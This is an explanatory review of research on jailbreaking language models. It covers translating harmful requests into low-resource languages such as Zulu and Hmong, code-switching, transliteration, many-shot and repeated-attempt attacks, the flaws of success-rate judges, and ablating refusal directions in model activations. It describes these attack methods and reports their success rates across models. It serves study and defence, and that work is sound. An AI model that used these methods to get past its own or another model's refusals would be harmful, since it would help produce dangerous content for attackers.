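# Attacks on language models that use low-resource languages, long contexts and extra computation

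## How models learn to refuse, and what counts as a successful attack

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta turn these models into chat assistants, and before release they train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a bomb or committing fraud. The assistants refuse fairly reliably when someone asks plainly, once, in English. Researchers have found that refusals are less reliable when the request is in a language with little training text, when it comes at the end of a very long prompt, or when the same person can ask thousands of times.

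### Pretraining and safety training

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model processes trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and its internal numbers (the weights) are adjusted until it predicts each next token well. Nearly all of the model's abilities, including its command of languages, begin at this stage, and most of the text is English. Takase and Honda (2026) point out in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* that about 90% of Llama 2's training data was English, although only about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, are in English. Common Crawl acknowledges that its archive already leans towards English, so the training data adds to an existing bias.

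Few developers publish how much of each language their training data contains. Takase and Honda therefore had each model generate 100,000 passages without a prompt and counted the languages. They could check the method on Llama 2, where their estimated ranking of languages agreed well with Meta's published one. All the openly available models they examined, even those designed to be multilingual, leaned much further towards English than the web archive does. Newer training recipes still lean heavily towards English. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers deliberately raised the share of German, but only to 7.2% of the main training phase. They started from the recipe for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, in which the whole multilingual share was 5%.

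The shortage is far greater for small languages. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) counts roughly 35 trillion words of English in large web collections and fewer than two billion each for Irish and Maltese. Researchers sort languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by how much text and other data exists for them, and a low-resource language has little text available for training. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. A table in *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, lists about 20.6 million web documents in Hindi and about 20.6 million in Croatian, which has perhaps a hundredth of the speakers. Hausa has tens of millions of speakers in West Africa and still counts as low-resource. All low-resource languages together have around 1.2 billion speakers, according to *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini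 and Bach, 2023). The borders between the groups are loose. Yong and colleagues classed Hindi as high-resource, Bengali and Thai as mid-resource, and Zulu and Guarani as low-resource.

A model that has only been pretrained has no particular tendency to refuse anything. Refusal comes from safety training, a later and much smaller stage. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model so that its replies score well with the second. Developers also train directly on harmful requests paired with refusals, or have an AI system do much of the grading against written principles. They then have testers attack the model and train it again on the attacks that succeeded.

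Most of these methods were developed mainly for English. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and found that the usual techniques depend on large sets of human-labelled examples, which most languages do not have. Safety tuning can also cover far fewer languages than a model's training data. According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), about 8% of Llama 3's training data was multilingual and covered a wide range of languages, but Meta tuned the model for safety in eight. Many providers add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs or outputs, so a harmful reply may have to get past two systems.

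### The attacker

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse. The usual formal setting comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). The attacker starts with a request the model would refuse, sends an altered version, and succeeds if the reply addresses the original request. The attacker can only send text and read replies, and has no access to the model's weights, its training data, the operator's standing instructions or the record of earlier messages. The attacker may choose each new message based on the last reply.

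Security researchers call this black-box access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, and can compute which changes to a prompt will make the model more likely to comply, or can retrain the model to stop refusing. Black-box attackers are much weaker but much more common, since anyone with an account can be one. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys both kinds of attack.

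Three ordinary resources make such an attacker stronger: a translation tool, a long context window and a budget for many attempts. Yong and colleagues noted that in 2023 Google's translation service charged two cents per thousand characters and covered 77 low-resource languages. A context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once.

The long context window matters because of in-context learning. A model given a few worked examples in a prompt will usually follow their pattern. Its weights don't change, and it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. Takase and Honda used in-context learning for a harmless purpose when they put six solved problems before each mathematics question in a test. A many-shot attack exploits it by filling a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.

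The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on inference-time compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. An attacker can use this compute to draw many replies from the model. In a best-of-N attack, for example, the attacker sends many varied copies of one request and succeeds if any copy gets a harmful answer. A defender can use it to let the model work longer on each reply. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and it can use some of those steps to consider whether to help at all. A claim that more compute makes models safer or less safe is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the attacker or the defender is using the compute.

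### What an attack success rate measures

Studies of jailbreaks nearly always report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. The name is slightly misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate counts goals reached rather than attacks that worked. If an attacker sends one request 500 times and gets one harmful answer, that request can count as a full success.

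The number of attempts can therefore affect the success rate more than any other factor. If each try has an independent probability p of drawing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is one in a hundred, 392 tries produce at least one harmful answer 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because an earlier paper had compared two attacks on a Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first attack had 392 replies per request to choose from and the second had only one, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

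Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain repetition, without a jailbreak. On a published set of 160 requests, the smallest Llama 2 chat model had a reported success rate of 31% with one reply per request. When they drew 50 replies to each unaltered request, with the model's word choice made more random, at least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best specialised attack on that model had a reported rate of 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap is not exact, but any new attack that uses many attempts should beat simple repetition by a clear margin before anyone calls it an advance.

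Even the starting figure of 31% is surprisingly high for a model with a reputation for caution, and the choice of requests partly explains why. The set included questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests in its category for forbidden political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, two that clearly would not, and seven that were borderline. Answering those two raises a model's attack success rate even though the policy allows it.

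Measuring an attack's success also requires deciding which answers are harmful. People do this best, but they are slow and expensive, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Definitions of success vary between judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used automated evaluators on the same human-labelled answers. JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete or fictionalised answer as a success, while StrongReject gives refusals a zero and grades everything else on how specific and convincing it is. On a set of 330 answers that excluded outright refusals, the most accurate evaluator wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Human labellers agreed with only about 65% of the successes flagged by JailbreakBench's evaluator. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks spread over several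 messages, switching judges changed the success rate on two models by about 30%.

A judge's errors do not cancel out when one compares two models. On average, the success rate a judge reports is the true rate times the share of real successes it catches, plus the failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. If it catches 90% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, it reports a success rate of 60%. If it catches 76% on the second and wrongly flags 16%, it reports 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use this case to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable models and still make one look much safer.

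Repeated attempts make the problem worse, because the judge can be wrong about each extra reply. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that StrongReject had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, the labellers found 1,437 of them harmful, about 22% (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). This seems at odds with Mu's results, where StrongReject came second of six. The two studies used different versions of it, but the rarity of real successes probably matters more. Schwinn and colleagues drew on attacks that sent up to 10,000 messages per request, and nearly all of those messages failed. When successes are that rare, even a judge with a small error rate will flag more harmless answers than harmful ones. Both of Mu's sets were in English only, and judges may make different errors in other languages.

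### Two reasons why refusals fail

Wei and colleagues gave the most widely used explanation of jailbreaks. Pretraining covers a vast range of text; safety training covers a narrow one. A model therefore has abilities in places where nobody taught it to refuse, and there it follows the request as it would any other. They named this mismatched generalisation. (They proposed a second failure as well, competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.)

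Their clearest evidence came from requests written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read them, and 91% of its replies were muddled or off the point. GPT-4, a stronger model, could read them, and that ability made it vulnerable. It refused nearly all of 32 harmful requests in plain English but gave harmful answers to 34% of them in Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem by themselves, because safety training has to cover each new skill. Both models are long out of date, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

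Mismatched generalisation remains an inferred explanation. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained GPT-4, and they called their own confirmation indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described it as a prominent hypothesis about poorly understood failures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the hypothesis in terms of data: safety training uses relatively few examples, and a model can fit their patterns too closely to recognise an unfamiliar attack.

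Refusals can also fail on the kinds of input that safety training covered. A model normally picks each token partly by chance, so it may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. An attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. Wei and colleagues measured a version of this by counting an attack as successful if any of 28 different jailbreaks worked on a request. The best single jailbreak succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 84% for Anthropic's Claude v1.3. When any of the 28 could count, the success rate was 100% for both models. Claude v1.3 refused all the role-play attacks, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other jailbreaks still worked on every request.

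Wider safety training can close a gap in coverage, but to counter repetition the developer has to make a lapse very unlikely or restrict the number of tries. If the chance of a lapse in the example above fell from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand, an attacker would still have about a 4% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, and about a 63% chance in 10,000 tries.

Translating a request into a low-resource language exploits mismatched generalisation. Yong and colleagues explain their results this way, arguing that GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to help but had too little safety training in Zulu to refuse. An attacker who tries several languages in turn also benefits from repeated attempts. The best-of-N attack relies mainly on repetition, although some of its altered copies of the request may also fall outside what safety training covered. The many-shot attack is harder to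 classify. It depends on in-context learning, an ability that comes from pretraining, and if safety training used mostly short conversations, very long prompts also fall outside what it covered. But the examples in the prompt also make the model more likely to comply, which is closer to a conflict of objectives than to a gap in coverage.

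## Translating harmful requests into low-resource languages

### The 2023 experiment on GPT-4

In 2023 Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent the translations to OpenAI's June release of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. They set GPT-4 to choose the most likely token at every step, which removes most of the randomness from its replies.

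The labellers counted a reply as a success for the attacker if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or suggested at least one step towards it. They counted refusals as failures, along with replies in which GPT-4 wrote that it didn't understand the language. They marked everything else "unclear".

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to just under 1% of the requests in English, 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. An attacker who tried all four low-resource languages and needed only one to work would have succeeded on 79% of the requests. Having four chances explains part of that figure, but four chances in high-resource languages (Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi) yielded only 11%. The mid-resource group reached 22%. Translation into Zulu alone worked about as well as a popular jailbreak of the time, which told the model in English to play an amoral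 character and succeeded on 56% of the same requests.

Ranking the four low-resource languages by success rate is a little misleading, because unclear replies lowered the rate. The attack succeeded less often in Hmong than in Zulu, although GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the requests in Hmong and 17% in Zulu. Unclear replies made up 67% of all replies in Hmong and 66% in Guarani, compared with 30% in Zulu and no more than 6% in any mid- or high-resource language. Some were nonsense or repeated one phrase. In others GPT-4 misunderstood the request, explaining what a virus is when the request was to release one, or treating a request for a hacking script as one for a theatre script. Often it only named the language and translated the request into English. Excluding unclear replies, 86% of the replies in Hmong were harmful, the highest share for any of the languages.

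Yong and colleagues did not determine whether Google Translate had mistranslated these requests or GPT-4 was not proficient enough in Hmong and Guarani. If the second explanation is right, a model with better Hmong and the same safety training would probably have given harmful answers more often.

The paper's standard for success was also low. In one of its two printed examples, GPT-4 was asked for a tool to get around government censorship and recommended a VPN, an ordinary privacy service. In the other, GPT-4 was asked in Scots Gaelic for bomb-making instructions, and the printed reply breaks off after the first step. The team behind the StrongREJECT evaluator tried to reproduce this second result. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4's full answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons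 and colleagues, 2024), by members of the same team, prints one reply in full. The reply opens alarmingly, then tells the reader to make a plan, find materials, put them together and test the result, without naming an explosive.

One reply is not enough to determine the true rate in Scots Gaelic, but the team found the same weakness across 37 jailbreaks. When they applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, nearly all of them lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from its usual 75%, and the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower it most. Yong and colleagues had also noticed that the English role-play jailbreak drew more detailed answers than translation did. Their figures of 53% and 79% are best read as the share of requests that GPT-4 engaged with, and an attacker probably got real help on a smaller share.

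### Speakers and attackers

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguished two scenarios. In the unintentional scenario, a person asks a question in their own language, such as Bengali, and gets an unsafe answer that the model would have withheld in English. In the intentional scenario, an attacker deliberately translates a request and adds a jailbreak instruction found online.

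To test both, Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. Most of the prompts came from a public Anthropic collection of attacks by human testers. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl and counted those below 0.1% as low-resource. This group included Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, though Yong and colleagues had put Bengali in the middle group. Deng and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses.

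With translation alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the prompts in English, 4% in high-resource languages, 11% in medium-resource languages and 15% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rate rose from 1% in English to 10% in low-resource languages. Bengali had the highest rate for both models, at 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13% for GPT-4.

The two experiments gave similar results in the languages they both tested, although these rates are far below those for Zulu. Both used the same version of GPT-4 and found a rate of about 13% in Bengali, and their figures for Arabic and Mandarin are within a percentage point of each other. The very high rates came from languages that Deng and colleagues did not test. An attacker who could pick whichever of their three low-resource languages worked got an unsafe answer to 23% of the prompts, compared with 79% for the four in the earlier experiment.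 Not every low-resource language weakened GPT-4 much. Its rate in Swahili was 6%, close to the 5% in Vietnamese, which counts as high-resource.

For the intentional scenario, Deng and colleagues put the English role-play jailbreak in front of each translated prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers 72% of the time in English and 81% on average in the other nine languages. GPT-4's rates were 28% and 41%. In Swahili, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 8% without the jailbreak to 83% with it. The choice of language mattered much less with the jailbreak. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate averaged 82% in the high-resource group and 79% in the low-resource group.

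Translating the jailbreak instruction as well weakened the attack. The average on GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages, presumably because the model no longer understood the instruction properly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats both scenarios on three models with a different set of requests. Translation alone produced low harmfulness scores, and adding the jailbreak instruction again made the attack much more effective.

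The unintentional scenario affects the most people in widely spoken languages. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents XSafety, a benchmark covering ten of the world's most widely used languages, including English. It has 2,800 items in each language, 200 for each of 14 safety problems, which range from insults and privacy to instructions that try to override the user's original question. Most of the items came from a Chinese benchmark. The team removed those tied to Chinese culture, translated the rest with Google Translate and paid professionals to correct the translations twice.

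Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo (again the June 2023 version), Google's PaLM 2, Meta's Llama 2 chat model and Vicuna, an open model trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Each model was safer in English than in any other language it supported. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe responses to 1% of the items in English and an average of 16% in the other nine languages, including 37% in Bengali. PaLM 2 had a smaller gap, with 10% in English and an average of 19% in the other languages, mainly because it did worse in English.

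Some of this gap has little to do with whether the model refuses. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst on a set of multiple-choice questions about physical safety, such as which of two ways of keeping warm is dangerous. If a model misreads the question and picks the wrong option, its answer counts as unsafe. The automatic judge, a version of ChatGPT, correctly labelled about 88% of the answers that people checked. When people checked a larger set of answers in eight languages, unsafe rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo were slightly lower on average, but English was still clearly the safest.

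### Mixed languages and unusual spelling

Code-switching means mixing two or more languages within one message. *Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) tested an exaggerated form, using GPT-4o to merge the ten language versions of each MultiJail prompt into one message that mixed nearly eight languages on average. On the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 14% in English, 21% in Javanese and 26% for the mixed messages. On the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 15% in English and 30% for the mixed messages. Adding more languages, or lower-resource ones, made the attack more effective.

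Claude 3 Sonnet was the exception, with a rate of 1% in English, 3% for the mixed messages and 13%, its highest, for plain Korean. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Anthropic had trained the model on the prompts behind MultiJail, since most of them came from data Anthropic had published. If so, the model's MultiJail results overstate its safety.

Their rates cannot be compared directly with those from 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the English MultiJail prompts in 2023 and to 15% of the same prompts in the later tests, which used a newer version of the model and different judging instructions.

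Transliteration means writing a language in a script other than its usual one. *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) covers two ways of writing Arabic in Latin letters. One is a formal system, used mostly by learners, with accented letters for sounds English lacks. The other, Arabizi, is the informal spelling that young Arabic speakers use in text messages. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer to a request written in the formal system. Arabic is a high-resource language by most counts, but Arabic in Latin letters is much rarer, and safety training had probably included very little of it.

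### Newer models, with and without a jailbreak

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and two sizes each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in ten languages. They used the AdvBench requests and 200 more from HarmBench, a broader public set, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Bengali appears in most of these studies, so it allows a rough comparison over time. The table gives the share of requests without an added jailbreak that got a harmful answer. Model sizes are in billions of weights.

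| Study | Model | Requests | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | AdvBench | 1.0% | 13.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 (June 2023) | MultiJail | 1.0% | 12.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | MultiJail | 0.6% | 28.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | XSafety | 1.0% | 37.4% |
| Atil and colleagues | GPT-4o | AdvBench | 0.2% | 0.8% |
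| Atil and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | AdvBench | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Atil and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | AdvBench | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Atil and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | AdvBench | 0.6% | 27.7% |
| Atil and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | AdvBench | 3.7% | 18.7% |
| Atil and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | AdvBench | 1.7% | 51.9% |

On AdvBench, the rate in Bengali fell from 13% on GPT-4 to under 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither of the newer models went above 2% in any of the ten languages. People judged the GPT-4 replies and a model judged the others, but the judging alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. None of the ten languages was as scarce online as Zulu, and the open models still had wide gaps between languages. Even the larger Qwen2.5 model, which did well in Bengali, gave harmful answers to 45% of the requests in Swahili. The two commercial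 models did somewhat worse on HarmBench, where GPT-4o's rates ranged from 3% to 8% and Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate was 6%, in both English and Swahili.

Atil and colleagues then added two jailbreaks, one that restates the request in formal logic notation and one that surrounds it with instructions that discourage refusal. Averaged over the six models, the safety ranking of the languages largely reversed. English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for requests in logical notation. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks. On the smaller Qwen2.5 model, for example, the logic jailbreak succeeded on 80% of the HarmBench requests in English and 12% in Swahili.

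They argue that a trick works only if the model understands it, and that models understand high-resource languages best. This fits the weaker results Deng and colleagues got in 2023 when they translated the role-play instruction. The scoring may also add to the effect, because Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe answers. A model that can't follow a logic puzzle in Telugu and gives an irrelevant reply therefore looks safe.

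The reversal is also an average of rankings, and the better-defended models often didn't follow it. With the instructions against refusal, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 15% of the HarmBench requests in English and 82% in Bengali. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 0% in English and 48% in Swahili. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to recognise this kind of prompt in English, and the training carried over poorly to these languages. Translating a jailbreak into a low-resource language may therefore make it much more successful or less successful, depending on whether the model resists that jailbreak in English.

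### Conversations in four African languages

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu on seven commercial models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 mini. All seven had successors by the time the paper appeared.

They first sent single translated requests, using the 47 MultiJail prompts that machine translation preserved best. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, in Zulu (17%) and Swahili (13%). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but with so few prompts the differences between languages could have been due to chance.

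Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone has become mostly ineffective, and they contrast their results with a rate of 83% in Swahili in 2023. This is the wrong comparison because Deng and colleagues got the 83% by adding a jailbreak instruction. With translation into Swahili alone they found 8%, so that rate may hardly have changed. The results for Zulu support the conclusion better. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the AdvBench requests in Zulu in 2023, and none of these seven models exceeded 17%, though on different requests.

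Conversations of several messages worked far better than single requests. Marx and Dunaiski took 55 conversations from a collection in which human testers had persuaded a model to comply. They sent the messages one after another, in English and in machine translation, regardless of the model's replies. In English, Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted best but still gave harmful answers in 53% of the conversations, while GPT-4o mini did so in 84%. On average, the attack worked better in English than in any of the four translations, but English had an advantage because every conversation had already succeeded once in its original wording.

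The models produced many irrelevant or nonsensical replies in Xhosa and Zulu, much as GPT-4 had in Hmong and Guarani. Marx and Dunaiski recruited native speakers to find out whether poor translation was the cause. The speakers corrected the translation of the opening message, then continued the conversation themselves for up to ten messages, adapting their approach to the model's replies. The average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%.

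| Language | Fixed messages | Human testers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

The figures by language give little support to Marx and Dunaiski's claim that the rise shows translation quality is the critical factor in low-resource languages. English rose by 15 points even though it needed no translation, probably because a person, unlike a fixed list of messages, can respond to what the model writes. Zulu and Xhosa rose by slightly less than English. Only Afrikaans rose by more, and by the paper's measures Google's translations into Afrikaans were already the best of the four. If bad translation had been the main obstacle, Zulu and Xhosa should have gained the most.

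The averages are not quite comparable either. The fixed messages went to all seven models, while the human testers used three. The 59.8% average gives each language equal weight, but weighting the human sessions the same way gives 72.1%, a rise of about 12 points. Success rates also varied between testers. In Zulu, one succeeded in 29% of the sessions and another in 79%. Swahili had only one tester, so its tiny gain is hard to interpret.

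The paper has some other evidence that translation matters, because success rates for the fixed messages correlated with translation quality at about 0.9. These correlations seem to compare averages for whole languages, and there were only four besides English. The languages that Google translates worst are probably also the ones the models handle worst, so the correlations cannot show whether lower success rates came from poor translations or from the models' weakness in those languages.

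If poor translation is what protects a model in Zulu, the protection will disappear as translation tools improve, even if the model doesn't change. A clean test would send the same messages to the same model in human and machine translation, without adapting them. Deng and colleagues did this in 2023 with single requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo in nine languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the human translations and 11.2% of the machine translations, so a free translation tool was already good enough for short requests. Longer conversations may be different, since errors can build up from one message to the next.

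## Why refusals learned in English fail in other languages

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may not have represented the request as harmful, or it may have represented the harm and answered anyway. The replies look the same in both cases, but researchers who have the model's weights can look for the difference inside it. In their account, the model must first represent the request as harmful, and that representation must then move its internal state far enough towards refusal. Either step can fail in a language the training barely covered.

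### The refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space where some directions correspond to concepts such as sentiment or topic.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

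r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

This difference of means gives one candidate for each layer and token position, and they kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. When they removed the part of the activations that lay along r, the models refused far fewer harmful instructions. When they added r, the models refused harmless ones. For example, one model, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

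The simplest rule that fits these results is a threshold. If h(x) is the activation for a prompt x, and r̂ is r scaled to length one, the model refuses when

r̂ · h(x) > τ

The left side is a score for how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, and τ is the score needed for a refusal. Suppose τ is 3, and a harmful request scores 5 in English but only 2 in translation, while harmless requests in the second language score about 0. The model refuses the harmful request in English but not in translation, even though the translated request still scores higher than harmless ones.

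The rule is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks the model cannot do. Many of the directions differed substantially, but adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. A single score is therefore a reasonable guide to whether a model will refuse, but a poor guide to the kind of refusal.

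A second complication, which matters more for other languages, is that the formula above can mix harmfulness with refusal, because models refuse most of the harmful prompts that go into it and answer most of the harmless ones. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a separate direction for each. For harmfulness, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the user's request. For refusal, they compared activations on refused and answered requests at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. They then asked models whether particular harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but pushing them along the refusal direction generally did not.

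### One direction, many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind XSafety) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 languages. They computed the refusal direction from English prompts and removed it while the models answered in the other languages. Refusals largely disappeared in every language where the models had been fairly safe before. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. A model apparently doesn't need a separate refusal mechanism for each language.

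Wang and colleagues tried to explain why the models were still less safe in some languages by measuring how cleanly the activations for harmful and harmless prompts separated into two groups. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap. English had the highest score on all three models they measured. They concluded that models separate harmful from harmless requests less well in other languages, which weakens the signal to refuse.

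Their own results for Yoruba don't fit this explanation well. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model and added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The table shows both sets of results.

| Study | Model | Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
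| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
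| Ivanova | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Ivanova | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

On the Qwen model, safety falls roughly in line with separation. On Llama 3.1, Yoruba has a better separation score than German, although the model failed to refuse 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group, which raises the score. The threshold rule suggests another reason. Two groups can lie far apart and still both fall below the threshold, so we cannot tell from separation alone whether a model will refuse.

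Ivanova also found that the direction is less universal than the earlier title suggests. Removing the English direction from the Qwen model almost eliminated refusals in all the languages, but removing a direction computed from Bashkir prompts had almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that directions from the least safe languages don't reliably control refusal anywhere. This is a little too strong, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Adding the English direction lowered compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik, the languages that most needed it.

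### Undetected harm and harm below the threshold

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, looked for both kinds of failure in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and the multilingual Aya Expanse. They paired 385 harmful AdvBench requests with harmless requests of similar structure and length. They produced versions in 18 languages, sorted into four tiers by how much training data exists, from tier 1, which includes English and Spanish, to tier 4, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guarani. They rewrote each pair in four ways: plain translation, code-switching, transliteration, and repeated translation back and forth.

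With plain translation, Llama 3.1 complied with about 8% of the harmful requests in tier 1 and more than 70% in tiers 3 and 4. The average compliance rate in tier 4 was close to 80% for Llama 3.1, about 55% for Qwen2.5 and about 35% for Aya.

Refusals fell most sharply between tiers 2 and 3. Ifebi and colleagues classed each combination of language and rewriting method by whether the model mostly refused or mostly complied. From tier 2 to tier 3, the share of combinations that were mostly refused fell from 75% to 31% for both Llama 3.1 and Aya, and from 88% to 50% for Qwen2.5. They also report that Aya mostly complied in 95% of the tier 4 combinations, which is hard to reconcile with its 35% average for plain translation in that tier. Training data was not the only factor, since the effect of transliteration depended more on a language's usual script, and the effect of code-switching varied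 less from tier to tier than that of translation.

Ifebi and colleagues trained probes to test whether the models had represented the harm. These probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a prompt is harmful. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In tiers 1 to 3 the AUC was 0.85 or higher, even in languages where the models often complied. In Yoruba and Zulu it fell towards 0.5 in the later layers.

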